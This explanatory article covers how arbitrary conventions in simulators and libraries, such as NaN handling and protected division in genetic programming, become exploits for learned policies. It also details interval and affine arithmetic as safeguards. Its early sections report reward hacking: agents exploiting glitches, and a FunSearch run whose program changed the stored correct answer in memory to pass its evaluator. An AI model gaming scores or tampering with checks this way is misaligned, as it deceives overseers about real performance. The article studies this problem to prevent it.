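# How arbitrary conventions in tools and simulators become exploitable edge cases for learned policies

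## What a convention is and when an optimizer can exploit it

Computer programs often receive requests that have no correct answer. Someone asks a calculator to divide by zero, or a physics simulator ends up with two solid bodies in the same place. The program has to return something or stop, and its designer picks the response, usually for convenience. Most people never run into this choice because they have no reason to make such requests on purpose. A learning system, however, tries a very large number of actions and keeps whichever score well, so it can come to depend on an arbitrary response that happens to raise its score. The resulting behavior looks excellent in training but fails or is meaningless elsewhere.

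In an early case from 1997, Robert Feldt, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried to evolve programs to control a braking system for landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and a computer decides how hard to brake the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) attributes this to an overflow, which happens when a number is too large for its storage format. Some programs created forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, so this extreme braking earned a perfect score.

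Feldt (1998) describes the braking task in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*. The simulator called the program once for every 10 meters of cable, and the program returned a brake pressure for the next 10. The aircraft weighed 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and came in at 30 to 100 meters per second. It had to stop within 335 meters, with no more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable and 2.8 g on the pilot, and the pull on the hook had to stay within what the airframe could bear. Every violation added a penalty, so a perfect program had a total of zero.

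An older account of what appears to be the same incident describes a different mechanism. According to *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002), the programs returned NaN ("not a number") at a crucial moment. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, produces this special value for calculations such as infinity minus infinity. The simulator handled NaN incorrectly, and the programs reached their goal without expending any energy.

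The 2002 version is probably right. It is 18 years closer to the event, and it better fits how the programs worked, because they used floating-point numbers, where a result that is too large normally becomes infinity, not zero. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division among the operations every program had, which is enough to produce a NaN. A NaN would also explain the score better than zero force, which keeps the cable and the pilot safe but leaves the aircraft rolling off the end of the runway. Every "greater than" test on a NaN is false, so the checks for "too much force" and "too far down the runway" could both have failed to trigger, though this is a reconstruction from how floating-point numbers behave. In either version, an answer that stood for no physical quantity got the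 best possible score.

The whole population of programs soon used the trick. Feldt found the fault by tracing a single run, then repaired the simulator, reviewed the rest of it and started again. Without the trick, the task was hard. The best of the 80 programs in the 1998 paper failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300. Feldt warned in that paper that the evaluation environment is a "single point of failure" for the whole method, since every program is tested in it.

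Much of the evidence in this area consists of stories like this one. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. A sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, adds 26 from machine learning more broadly, 16 of them new. The collections are good evidence that exploits happen under very different search methods, and they are useful for studying how. They don't show how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd occurred. They probably also miss small exploits. Feldt got suspicious because the scores were too good too soon, but an exploit that raised scores by a few percent might have gone straight into the results.

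### Terms and a formal picture

A *primitive* is a basic operation that an environment or tool offers, such as a division, one step of a physics simulation or a call to a web service. A *convention* is the answer a designer chose for a case where the primitive has no natural one. One kind of convention is a *default value*, which the system uses when the caller omits an input.

A *policy* is a trained system that chooses outputs, such as a formula, a program, a neural controller or a language model. The *optimizer* is the process that searches for a high-scoring policy, such as evolution or reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Feldt's policies were braking programs, and the optimizer was genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation, recombination and selection. The *harness* is the software around a policy that runs its actions, supplies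 its tools and scores the result. Feldt's harness consisted of the simulator and the code that added up the penalties. An *exploit* is behavior that scores well because of a convention or fault but does not do the intended task.

In mathematical terms, a primitive with gaps is a *partial function*: a function f that has a value only for inputs in some set D. Running code needs an answer for every input, so the environment contains a completed version, g:

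- g(x) = f(x) when x is in D
- g(x) = c when x is outside D

Here c is the convention, either a fixed number or a rule for making one up. Training computes every score with g. The designer cares about f, but f is undefined outside D, and all that counts there is what actually happens when someone uses the policy.

Suppose a policy steps outside D in a fraction q of cases. Let h be its average score on the other cases, and assume that those scores are sound. Let r be the score that c earns, and v what the outcome is really worth to the designer. Then:

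- training score = (1 − q)h + qr
- real worth = (1 − q)h + qv

The two differ by q(r − v). If h stays fixed, raising q raises the training score whenever r is greater than h. So an exploit requires that the optimizer can reach inputs outside D and that c gives those inputs a score higher than h.

Whether a policy can reach an edge case depends partly on what it can output. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. When it played one, opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A network with a narrower output range could not have made the move.

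Whether an optimizer finds an exploit also depends on how strong its search is. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent with a reported success rate of 40 percent that stayed on the first level. It ate a mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change appearance at random, and the scoring code counted the task as complete when a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had never found this exploit. The researchers suspected that their method found it by exploring more deeply. If so, finding no exploits with a weak optimizer is poor evidence that an environment is safe under a stronger one.

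Whether an exploit raises a policy's reward depends on the honest score the policy can manage at that point in training, which may be far below the best possible. In a Minecraft experiment at OpenAI, a glitch in the crafting menu made an item appear in the player's inventory without the player having made it, and the reward counted the item. An agent that had first learned from a broad range of human play exploited the glitch and failed to learn even the steps toward a pickaxe. An agent that had learned only from the first minutes of human games, when people make basic tools, did not exploit it. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' hypothesis that the second agent was already better at real crafting, which leads to larger rewards later. In Feldt's simulator, no amount of honest skill could have earned more than the exploit, because the false answer already had a perfect score.

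### Three ways to fail

Feldt's programs illustrate a *sought* convention. Training rewards c, so the optimizer increases q. By the end of training, the score no longer measures the task.

A convention can also be *dormant*. The policy never leaves D in training, so q is zero and the optimizer has no reason to favor or avoid c. The policy meets c only *off-distribution*, on inputs or in conditions unlike those in training. Feldt scored each program on 25 landings during evolution. A program that divided by a sensor reading could pass all 25 and first read zero on a real runway. This would not be an exploit, and the training scores would not reveal the problem. The tic-tac-toe programs that crashed are a real example, although they were mostly conventional search programs and not learned policies. They expanded the board to fit any move, which did no harm until an opponent played an extremely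 distant one.

A convention can also be *shifted*, meaning that it differs between training and use. Babak Hodjat was testing a system for distributed evolution when it solved a logic problem with what seemed like too few rules. The experimenters suspected an exploit, but when they checked every possible case, the solution was always right. Lehman and colleagues explain that it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules. This is legitimate on that engine, but some answers could change on an engine that uses a different order. A policy can therefore do its task legitimately and still depend on a convention, a risk that the two conditions for an exploit don't cover.

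One policy can fail in more than one of these ways. A braking program that learned to output NaN was already worthless in the simulator. If it had been connected to real brakes, the hardware might also have handled that meaningless signal differently from the simulator.

### Conventions, bugs and badly chosen objectives

Not every exploit involves a convention. Dharna and colleagues divide their cases into two groups. In the first, the agent games the objective. Its behavior is valid under the scoring rules, but the rules reward the wrong thing. In the second, the agent exploits a glitch or omission in the environment, though the objective may be reasonable. The usual fix is to change the reward in the first case and the environment in the second.

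Agents in a set of combat tasks built on the video game StarCraft II exploited two conventions. The designers rewarded damage to enemy shields, and some shields grow back, so the agents let their enemies recover and then hit them again for more reward. In other runs, the agents left the zone where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

Conventions belong on the environment side of this division, but they need not be malfunctions. Unlike a bug, a documented convention does what its author meant, and any user can look it up. The 2002 version of Feldt's case involves both a convention and a bug, because NaN is standard behavior in floating-point arithmetic and the simulator failed to handle it.

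The line between objective and environment is also "fuzzy," as Dharna and colleagues put it. They point out that the StarCraft runaways would have counted as gaming the objective if the designers had fixed them with a penalty instead of changing the boundary. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a badly specified objective, but it could equally be called a fault in the environment, because the physicists' energy model had no check against it.

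These distinctions do not affect the optimizer, because the training score depends on r, and r is the same whether c comes from a documented decision, a typing error or a case nobody thought about. Evolution copies programs that score well, reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely, and neither uses the documentation as an input.

The same goes for constraints that experts consider too obvious to write down. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on a project to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, recalled a learned controller that kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to use it again. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Riedmiller described reinforcement learning as exploiting everything it can "without the notion of whether it's a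 bug or whether it's intended".

A language model may well be able to recognize an exploit, because its training text includes manuals and bug reports. But that knowledge is part of the policy, and optimization still depends on the score. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs returned complex numbers to scoring code that expected real numbers. In another case, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

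## Protected division in formula search

Division by zero is about the simplest case of a primitive being undefined for some input, and anyone can check its consequences by hand. It causes problems in *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression fixes the formula's structure in advance, such as a straight line, and finds the best slope and intercept. Symbolic regression searches for the structure too, so the result could be a line, a ratio, a logarithm or a combination of these.

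A common way to search is genetic programming. gplearn's *Introduction to GP*, part of the manual for a Python library, describes a typical run:

1. The program builds a population of random formulas from a set of functions, such as +, −, × and ÷, plus variables and constants.
2. It calculates each formula's error on the training data.
3. It draws a small group of formulas at random and makes the one with the lowest error a parent.
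4. It cuts a random piece out of the parent and puts in a random piece of another winner (*crossover*), or a newly made random piece (*mutation*).
5. It repeats this with the new population until some formula is good enough or the run reaches its limit.

Crossover swaps pieces of formulas without regard to what they mean. Suppose the training data has x = 1, 2 and 3, and the parents are x/(x + 3) and x(x − 2). Both are defined at all three points. If crossover replaces x + 3 with x − 2, the child is x/(x − 2), which is undefined at x = 2. The same swap inside log(x + 3) gives log(x − 2), which is undefined at x = 1 and x = 2.

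Genetic programming therefore normally requires *closure*, meaning that every primitive must accept any value that another primitive can produce. A function that expects a number should not receive a true/false value, and it must return a valid result for every number it does receive. Closure also applies outside arithmetic. In a program that steers a robot, the designer might make "move forward" do nothing when the robot is facing a wall.

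According to the gplearn manual, without closure, a single division by zero makes a formula's total error infinite, even if the formula is almost perfect everywhere else.

John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* dealt with this by replacing the functions with altered versions, known as *protected operators*. Protected division returns 1 whenever the denominator is 0 (Dick's 2017 paper *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* also attributes this rule to the book). The protected logarithm and square root ignore the sign of their input, so the square root of −9 is 3, and the logarithm of 0 is set to 0.

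Koza's protected power function also ignored the sign of the base, but it still needed protection against division by zero, which occurs when zero is raised to the power −1.

Returning 1 for division by zero is useful because it makes x/x equal 1 for every x, including 0. Since x − x always equals 0, evolution can then easily produce both 1 and 0, two constants that formulas often require.

### What the convention makes possible

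The same two expressions can be put to worse use. Consider

(x − x)/(x − k)

The numerator is always 0, so the expression equals 0 wherever x differs from k. At x = k the denominator is also 0, and protected division returns 1 by convention. The expression is therefore an indicator function for the point x = k.

A formula can use one switch for each training point. If the points are (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the formula is

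F(x) = y₁(x − x)/(x − x₁) + … + yₙ(x − x)/(x − xₙ)

At each training point, exactly one switch is on, and it contributes that point's y. F therefore fits any data perfectly, including pure noise, as long as no x appears twice with different y values.

For the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the obvious pattern is y = 2x, which gives 5 at x = 2.5. F also has no training error, but only because of the convention. It predicts 0 at x = 2.5 and at every other x outside the training data.

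This shows that the convention makes a formula like F possible, not that evolution usually finds one. Counting every function, variable and constant, F has 29 parts, while 2x has three. With 20 training points, F would need 199 parts, and each switch would need exactly the right k. Many systems also penalize long formulas. But evolution can lower the training error without building all of F. If a reasonable formula misses one training point badly, adding a single switch fixes that point and leaves the others unchanged, though the switch only stores the answer for that point.

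Choosing a constant other than 1 would not help. If a/0 returns c, then c would have to be 0 to avoid a jump in 0/(x − k) and 1 to avoid a jump in (x − k)/(x − k). If a designer picks 0, the formula 1 − (x − k)/(x − k) is the same switch as before.

### How a cutoff gets chosen

Dividing by a tiny number gives an enormous one, so some systems use a cutoff instead of checking only for an exact zero. In gplearn, division returns 1 if the denominator is within 0.001 of zero, and the logarithm returns 0 for inputs in that range.

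A cutoff makes the switches easier to evolve because k only has to be approximately right. With gplearn's division, (x − x)/(x − k) is on for every x within 0.001 of k.

The library's source code, by Trevor Stephens, contains another switch. Besides division, users can turn on a separate function for 1/x, which returns 0 near zero, where division returns 1. Subtracting this function from 1 divided by x therefore gives 1 when x is within 0.001 of zero and 0 otherwise.

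gplearn's developer explained the origin of the 0.001 threshold in a public GitHub discussion, *Improve closure by returning more reasonable values*. A user had asked whether gplearn's return values were widely accepted and why a small denominator should produce 1. Another participant thought that 0.001 was rather high. The developer replied that the choice had been a "bit of hand wringer" because it wasn't clear what should count as small or big. Nobody had challenged the number before. The developer had wanted a value that would not make the outputs explode too much, and took 0.001 from the sample program in a genetic programming textbook, assuming that the textbook's authors wouldn't spread something unreasonable.

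The developer had to pick some value and reasonably looked for a respectable precedent. But gplearn returns 1 below the cutoff, while the textbook's program, which has the same cutoff, returns the numerator, so 3/0 is 3.

The *Symbolic Regression Problem* tutorial for DEAP, another Python library, protects only against division by exactly zero. An early version of HeuristicLab, a program for experimenting with optimization methods, used a far smaller cutoff and returned 0.

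| System | Denominator that triggers the rule | Result of 3/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Koza (1992) | Exactly 0 | 1 |
| Textbook sample program | Within 0.001 of 0 | 3 |
| gplearn, division | Within 0.001 of 0 | 1 |
| DEAP tutorial | Exactly 0 | 1 |
| HeuristicLab, early version | Below 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 |

Because of these differences, a formula can behave differently when someone moves it to another system. The printed formula shows only an ordinary division sign, not the library's convention for protected division. The behavior can even change within one language. The DEAP tutorial's function catches the error that Python raises on division by zero and returns 1. NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, doesn't raise that error, so the same function returns infinity for NumPy numbers.

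Whether a value falls below a fixed cutoff also depends on its units. A thickness of half a millimeter is 0.0005 in meters, so gplearn returns 1 for anything divided by it. In millimeters the same thickness is 0.5, and gplearn divides by it normally.

Nesting can widen the range of inputs that give wrong results. One of the target formulas in Dick's tests contains the term 1/(1 + x⁻⁴), which is almost 0 when x is small. Suppose evolution produces this term with x⁻⁴ written as 1 divided by x⁴. gplearn's cutoff then applies whenever x⁴ is at most 0.001, which happens when x is between about −0.18 and 0.18. In that range the term evaluates to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, although its true value never exceeds 0.001. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic would give the right value without protection, even at x = 0, where x⁻⁴ becomes infinite and 1 divided by infinity is 0.

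gplearn's users can add functions of their own, and the library makes some basic checks for closure. Stephens's code tries the new function on inputs of 0 and −1 and rejects it if any result is infinite or undefined. The exponential function passes easily, yet in standard double-precision arithmetic it overflows to infinity for inputs above about 710. A few sample inputs can catch the most common mistakes, but they can't establish that a function is safe for everything evolution might feed it.

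### Poles between the training points

A formula can also fail in a more ordinary way, without switches, if a denominator reaches zero between the training points. This creates a *pole*, where the formula's value goes toward infinity.

Suppose the earlier data had a little noise: (1, 2), (2, 3.9) and (3, 6.1). The formula 2x now has a total error of 0.2. Evolution might try

2x + 0.05/(x − 2.5)

This formula matches the second and third points exactly and misses the first by about 0.03. Its training error is lower, so evolution will favor it unless a length penalty outweighs the difference. At x = 2.6 it predicts 5.7, which is still tolerable, but closer to 2.5 its predictions swing widely. Under gplearn's rule, it predicts about −45 just before the cutoff band, about 6 inside the band and about 55 just after it.

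True division has a pole in the same place, so the convention doesn't create it, and the predictions of −45 and 55 come from valid divisions. Protection only supplies a value at the center of the pole. None of the three training points triggers it, so the convention is dormant in the sense used in the previous section.

Protection can still help such a formula survive. If the training data also had a point at x = 2.5, true division would make the error there infinite, and evolution would almost certainly discard the formula. With Koza's division, the formula would predict 6, which is wrong by about 1. In a large data set, small gains at many other points could outweigh that error.

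Poles are also easy to miss in testing. In this example, the extra term shifts the prediction by 1 or more only when x is within 0.05 of the pole, which is 5 percent of the range from 1 to 3. A test set of 20 random points has about a 36 percent chance of including none from that region. In that case, the formula would look better than 2x on the training data and nearly as good on the test data.

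### How much harm protected operators do

Researchers compared formulas evolved from different sets of functions on a benchmark of 43 symbolic regression problems. They used very large test sets, which make a narrow pole much harder to miss. Koza's protected division and protected power function both made formulas worse on new data, and the researchers recommended avoiding them.

The result held in two kinds of system, one that evolved formulas as trees and one that used grammatical evolution, in which each individual is a string of numbers that a grammar translates into a formula. It also held when the researchers chose the final formula with a moderately sized set of held-back data, a common safeguard against fitting the training data too closely that evidently isn't enough here. The pole example suggests a reason, since a held-back set of that size can miss the bad region just as a small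 test set can.

The benchmark is much broader than a few worked examples and is good evidence that these operators hurt predictions, but it is weaker evidence of why. A bad test score could come from formulas that rely on the returned 1, or from poles that would also occur with true division. Dick favors the first explanation, writing that genetic programming often takes advantage of the "particular nuances" of protected operators to fit the training data.

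Both mechanisms probably contribute, but they need different fixes. To tell them apart quickly, one could change the 1 to another number in a finished formula and measure its training error again. If the error jumps, the formula was relying on the convention. If it stays the same, the convention did not affect the training score, and any wild predictions have another cause.

### The case for protection, and what other systems do

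Protected operators have lasted for decades because they take only a line or two of code and give every formula a usable score. The obvious alternative is to use ordinary division and penalize any formula that fails. But if many formulas fail, much of the population gets the same terrible score, and selection has little basis for choosing among them. A failed formula that is nearly right may also contain useful pieces that crossover could reuse.

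In the gplearn discussion, one participant proposed treating an undefined result as an infinite error, which would remove the need to protect each function separately. Another objected that giving a formula the worst possible score is much the same as deleting it, and preferred a smaller penalty so that parts of it could survive. The reply was that unstable formulas should be removed, and that there are other ways to keep a population diverse.

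The first participant also suggested capping every error at 1,000 and giving undefined results that maximum. The cap is as arbitrary as gplearn's 0.001, and the participant admitted to finding no scientific reference for it. Its advantage over returning 1 is that a formula can't improve its score at a training point by dividing by zero there, because an undefined result always gets the largest possible error.

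Protected operators may also speed up training. On one test problem, Dick found that both protected and unprotected operators reduced training error faster than interval arithmetic, which works out a formula's possible outputs in advance and rejects any formula that might fail. The speed therefore seems to come mostly from skipping this strict check, and the made-up return value may add little.

*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) notes that protection by substituting a value, or a penalty that removes failing formulas, guarantees good behavior only on the training points. A formula can still misbehave on new data. The survey also lists a more drastic option, allowing only functions that are never undefined.

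Leaving out division can keep a search from finding some formulas. *GSR* (2022) describes a symbolic regression method that builds formulas as weighted sums of simpler terms and has no general division. The method can recover some quotients through logarithms or reciprocals, but only when the target formula has a single term, so it does poorly on several standard benchmark problems. Adding division is possible but would greatly increase the number of combinations to search.

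*Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression* (2019) takes a middle course by dropping individual terms and keeping the rest of the formula. Its formulas are also weighted sums, and before fitting the weights, the program evaluates each term separately and removes any that fail on a training point. The user can add protection to the finished formula in case it later receives a bad input, which I think is the most sensible use of protection.

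The search never uses the substitute value, so the evolved formulas can't depend on it. The remaining risk is that someone gets an arbitrary number for a bad input and mistakes it for a real prediction.

Other researchers replace division with a smooth operator that has no pole. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) uses one called the analytic quotient and cites earlier findings that it helps with new data while protected division does not. In the 43-problem benchmark, adding this operator together with the sine function improved the fit to training data and the predictions on new data.

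The DEAP tutorial still teaches Koza's rule, and gplearn-cuda, a version of gplearn that runs on graphics processors, also has division return 1 near zero, according to its *API reference*. Some newer work mixes the approaches. *Fast and Efficient Local Search for Genetic Programming Based Loss Function Learning* (2024) evolves the formulas that measure a neural network's error during training. It criticizes an earlier system for using unprotected functions that could produce undefined or imaginary results. Its system replaces division with the analytic quotient but keeps protected versions of the logarithm and square root.

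## Interval arithmetic and smooth replacements for division

Protected division returns an arbitrary number whenever the result would be undefined. One alternative is to check in advance whether a formula could fail, and reject it if so. The other is to replace division with a similar function that is defined for every input.

The first approach uses *interval arithmetic*, which means calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, the program represents it as [0, 1]. Each operation has a rule for turning the ranges of its inputs into a range for its result:

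- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the least to the greatest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] runs from the least to the greatest of a/c, a/d, b/c and b/d, but is undefined if [c, d] contains 0

The logarithm is undefined if any part of its input range is zero or negative. (The table in Dick's 2017 paper misprints the rules for multiplication and division, combining a with b and c with d.)

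The program starts with the ranges of the variables and uses them to compute the range of each larger expression. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. In x/(y + 0.5), the denominator has the range [0.5, 1.5]. Dividing each endpoint of x's range by each endpoint of the denominator's range gives 0, 0, 2 and 2/3, so the result lies in [0, 2] and the program accepts the formula. In x/(y − 0.5), the denominator has the range [−0.5, 0.5], which contains 0, so the program rejects the formula.

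The same interval check rejects both kinds of bad formula that protected division allows. It rejects the switch (x − x)/(x − k) whenever k is within the range of x. It also rejects 2x + 0.05/(x − 2.5) for x between 1 and 3, even if no training point is near 2.5. Because the check covers every value in the range, it detects narrow poles that a random test set can miss.

### Evidence that the check works

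*Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* (Keijzer, 2003) introduced interval arithmetic to symbolic regression and reported much better predictions across 15 problems. The method assigned an infinite error to any formula that might have a pole, so such formulas never became parents during evolution.

Keijzer also changed how formulas earn their scores. Before measuring the error of a formula f, *linear scaling* finds the constants a and b that make a + b·f fit the data best. If t stands for the target values and p for the formula's outputs, with bars for averages, then

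b = Σ(t − t̄)(p − p̄) / Σ(p − p̄)² and a = t̄ − b·p̄

If the target is 3x² + 7, for example, the formula x² gets a perfect score. Evolution only has to find the right shape.

A later project used interval arithmetic to estimate the concentration of phytoplankton in the ocean from satellite measurements. According to *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010), the interval check slightly worsened the fit to the training data but prevented extreme errors on new data, which always occurred in some runs without it.

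Dick returned to one of Keijzer's problems, in which the target is x₁ to the power x₂ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier work, genetic programming without interval arithmetic had failed to find a meaningful solution in 98 percent of runs. Dick compared protected operators, unprotected operators and interval checks in 100 runs each. Every run evolved a population of 200 formulas for 250 generations on 20 random training points, and the results were tested on a grid of 10,000 points.

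With unprotected operators, 82 of the 100 runs failed to find a meaningful solution. Protected operators also performed badly. The runs with interval checks had a worse training error but predicted much better on the test grid.

These failure rates depend heavily on the rest of the system. On one problem, Keijzer reported severe overfitting in 98 percent of runs without intervals. When Pennachin and colleagues repeated the experiments, their highest rate was 7 percent. They suspect that Keijzer's system was better at fine-tuning constants, which would make it easier to fit a pole between two training points. If so, a stronger optimizer made the unprotected system less reliable.

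### Preventing invalid formulas

Interval checks slowed training in Dick's experiment because evolution kept producing invalid formulas, whose share of the population hardly fell over the 250 generations. Each invalid formula took up a place without being a useful parent, so the search worked as if it had a smaller population.

Selection can't prevent invalid expressions, because combining valid pieces can produce one. Suppose x/(y + 0.5) is a valid parent, and mutation replaces y + 0.5 with y − 0.5. The new piece is valid by itself, but as a denominator it causes a division by zero when y = 0.5. Mutation can introduce this error in every generation, however good the parents are.

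Dick's solution was to use the ranges to build formulas as well as to score them. The first of two algorithms creates the starting population. It builds the inputs, calculates their ranges and then picks an operator that is valid for them, rather than choosing the operator first.

The second algorithm repairs formulas after crossover or mutation:

1. It goes to the operator directly above the changed piece and recalculates its range.
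2. If the result is undefined, it tries the available operators in random order and keeps the first valid one.
3. It moves up one level and repeats the check until it reaches the top of the formula.
4. If no operator works at some point, the formula gets a very poor score.

In the example above, the repair might turn x/(y − 0.5) into x(y − 0.5), which has the range [−0.5, 0.5]. The new formula is very different, and there is no reason to expect it to fit the data better. But evolution can at least score it and build on it, which it can't do with a rejected formula.

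Dick tested these *interval-aware* operators on eight more problems. Training error fell faster than with interval checks alone on most of them, and about as fast as with protected operators on all but two. So most of the slowdown came from wasted offspring, and a search can avoid that waste without going back to made-up values.

Dick was most surprised by the result on the target 1/(1 + x₁⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + x₂⁻⁴). Both inputs appear in denominators and have ranges that include zero, which should make the formula very hard to find with interval arithmetic. The interval-aware version still matched protected operators. Dick suspects that evolution found a substitute for the division, but did not examine the formulas closely enough to confirm this.

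### When the ranges mislead

An interval check is reliable only if the input ranges it starts from cover the values the formula will later receive. In six of the eight problems, Dick estimated these ranges from the training data. If the training values of x run from 1 to 3, a formula such as 1/(x − 0.5) passes the check but still divides by zero when x is 0.5.

This seems to have happened with a data set on ozone, where neither version of interval arithmetic prevented extreme test errors. Dick found that the training data often covered the inputs' true ranges poorly. On another data set, Servo, the training and test ranges matched well and the problem did not occur.

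Dick then reran the four most troublesome problems with ranges from earlier work or the full data set. The extreme errors disappeared. A few poor formulas remained for ozone, but Dick attributes those to unsuccessful searches.

The rerun is convincing evidence that bad ranges were to blame, but measuring the full data set means looking at the test inputs, which is impossible when they don't exist yet. In practice, the ranges have to come from knowledge of the subject. Dick gives the example of a person's age, which can't be negative and has never been known to exceed 123.

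A correct range can also rule out a correct answer. Some of Dick's runs without intervals found

e^(log(x₁) · x₂)

or something very close to it. This equals x₁ to the power x₂ everywhere except at x₁ = 0, where the logarithm is undefined. Since the declared range of x₁ included 0, the interval check would always have rejected it.

The rejection is strict but correct, because the formula's value at zero depends on the software. Koza's protected logarithm sets log 0 to 0, so the formula returns 1 whenever x₁ = 0, although the right answer is 0 for every positive x₂. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gets those cases right, because log 0 becomes minus infinity and e to the power of minus infinity is 0. It fails only when both inputs are 0, which produces a NaN. A user who knows that x₁ never reaches zero can declare a range that starts slightly above zero, and the formula will pass.

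### Formulas that use a variable twice

Interval arithmetic also rejects some formulas that can never fail, because it treats each occurrence of a variable as if it were independent. For x between 0 and 1, it computes the range of x − x as [−1, 1], though x − x is always 0.

Consider 1/(x² − x + 1) with the same range for x. The calculation for the denominator goes as follows:

- x² has the range [0, 1]
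- x² − x has the range [−1, 1]
- x² − x + 1 has the range [0, 2]

The calculated range includes 0, so the program rejects the formula. But the denominator's true minimum is 0.75, at x = 0.5. The calculated minimum of 0 would require x² to be 0 while x is 1.

Whether a formula passes can also depend on how it is written. The same denominator equals (x − 0.5)² + 0.75, and interval arithmetic on that form gives the exact range, [0.75, 1]. Splitting the range of x can help too. If the program checks the original form separately for x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, it gets lower bounds of 0.5 and 0.25, so the formula passes. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables.

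Pennachin and colleagues used *affine arithmetic* instead, which keeps track of where the uncertainty in each quantity comes from. It writes a variable as a central value plus one or more unknown amounts. For x between 0 and 1, this gives

x = 0.5 + 0.5ε

where ε is some number between −1 and 1. Every appearance of x uses the same ε, so x − x is exactly 0.

Multiplication is harder because it produces ε². A simple method replaces the squared term with a new unknown, δ, that also lies between −1 and 1. The example then becomes:

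- x² = 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25δ
- x² − x + 1 = 0.75 + 0.25δ

The 0.5ε terms cancel, and the denominator's range is [0.5, 1]. That is wider than the true range of [0.75, 1], but it doesn't include zero, so the formula passes.

Affine arithmetic sometimes gives looser bounds than interval arithmetic. If x and y both lie between 2 and 8, interval arithmetic gives their product its true minimum of 4, while the simple affine method above gives −14. A program using the affine bound would then reject log(xy), even though xy is always positive. Pennachin and colleagues therefore calculated both ranges at each such step and kept the tighter bounds.

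Their tighter ranges also made a second test possible. A formula can pass the check for poles and still produce absurd values. For example, 1/(y + 0.001) passes for y between 0 and 1, but it can reach 1,000. The researchers added a version that rejected any formula whose possible outputs went beyond the range of the training targets by more than half its width on either side. For targets between 0 and 10, it allowed outputs from −5 to 15.

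The experiment tested four systems on Keijzer's 15 problems, with 150 runs each. For the four hardest problems, the table shows the share of runs whose final formula did worse on the test data than always predicting the average.

| Target formula | Protected operators | Interval arithmetic | Affine arithmetic | Affine arithmetic with output limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + sin((x − 1)(y − 1)) | 83% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
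| 6 sin(x) cos(y) | 98% | 33% | 43% | 4% |
| 8/(2 + x² + y²) | 84% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| x³/5 + y³/2 − y − x | 73% | 8% | 4% | 1% |

The biggest improvement came with interval arithmetic, but the interval check was not the only cause. The three systems on the right also used linear scaling, which the protected system lacked. In the experiments, neither scaling nor range checks alone gave reliably good results.

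Affine arithmetic by itself made little difference. It accepts harmless formulas that interval arithmetic would reject, but these problems apparently didn't require them. This may be partly because the function set included x² as a separate operation, which interval arithmetic handles well. The benefit came from the output limits, since ordinary interval arithmetic usually gives ranges that are too wide for this purpose.

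The output limits made the training error worse on several problems. For 6 sin(x) cos(y), it rose from 33 to 53 percent of the error from always predicting the average. The limits are also arbitrary, much like the cutoffs in protected division, but a formula gains nothing by crossing them because the program rejects it. However, the program also rejects a correct formula if the true values go well beyond those in the training data.

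Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos later applied the full system to forecasting in *Improved Time Series Prediction and Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic*. At two Brazilian weather stations, all its runs predicted daily wind speed better than a constant average did. With protected operators, 60 percent of runs did so at one station and 20 percent at the other. However, the two systems' typical errors differed by less than 2 percent, so many of the failed runs must have failed narrowly. The new system took three to five times as long to run, though the researchers expected storing the ranges of unchanged pieces to save much of that time.

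### Constraints on a formula's shape

Someone who knows roughly how a system behaves can use intervals to enforce that behavior as well as to rule out poles. For example, an engineer might know that a quantity never falls as the temperature rises, so the formula's derivative with respect to temperature must never be negative. The program can work out the derivative and calculate its range with the same interval rules.

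In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) built this into two evolutionary systems. One gave the worst possible score to any formula that might break a constraint, and the other kept such formulas in a separate population. The input ranges came from prior knowledge instead of the data, which avoids the problem Dick found with ozone. On 19 artificial and four real problems, both systems found formulas that met the constraints, while the unmodified versions did not. But the constrained formulas had larger errors on both training and test data.

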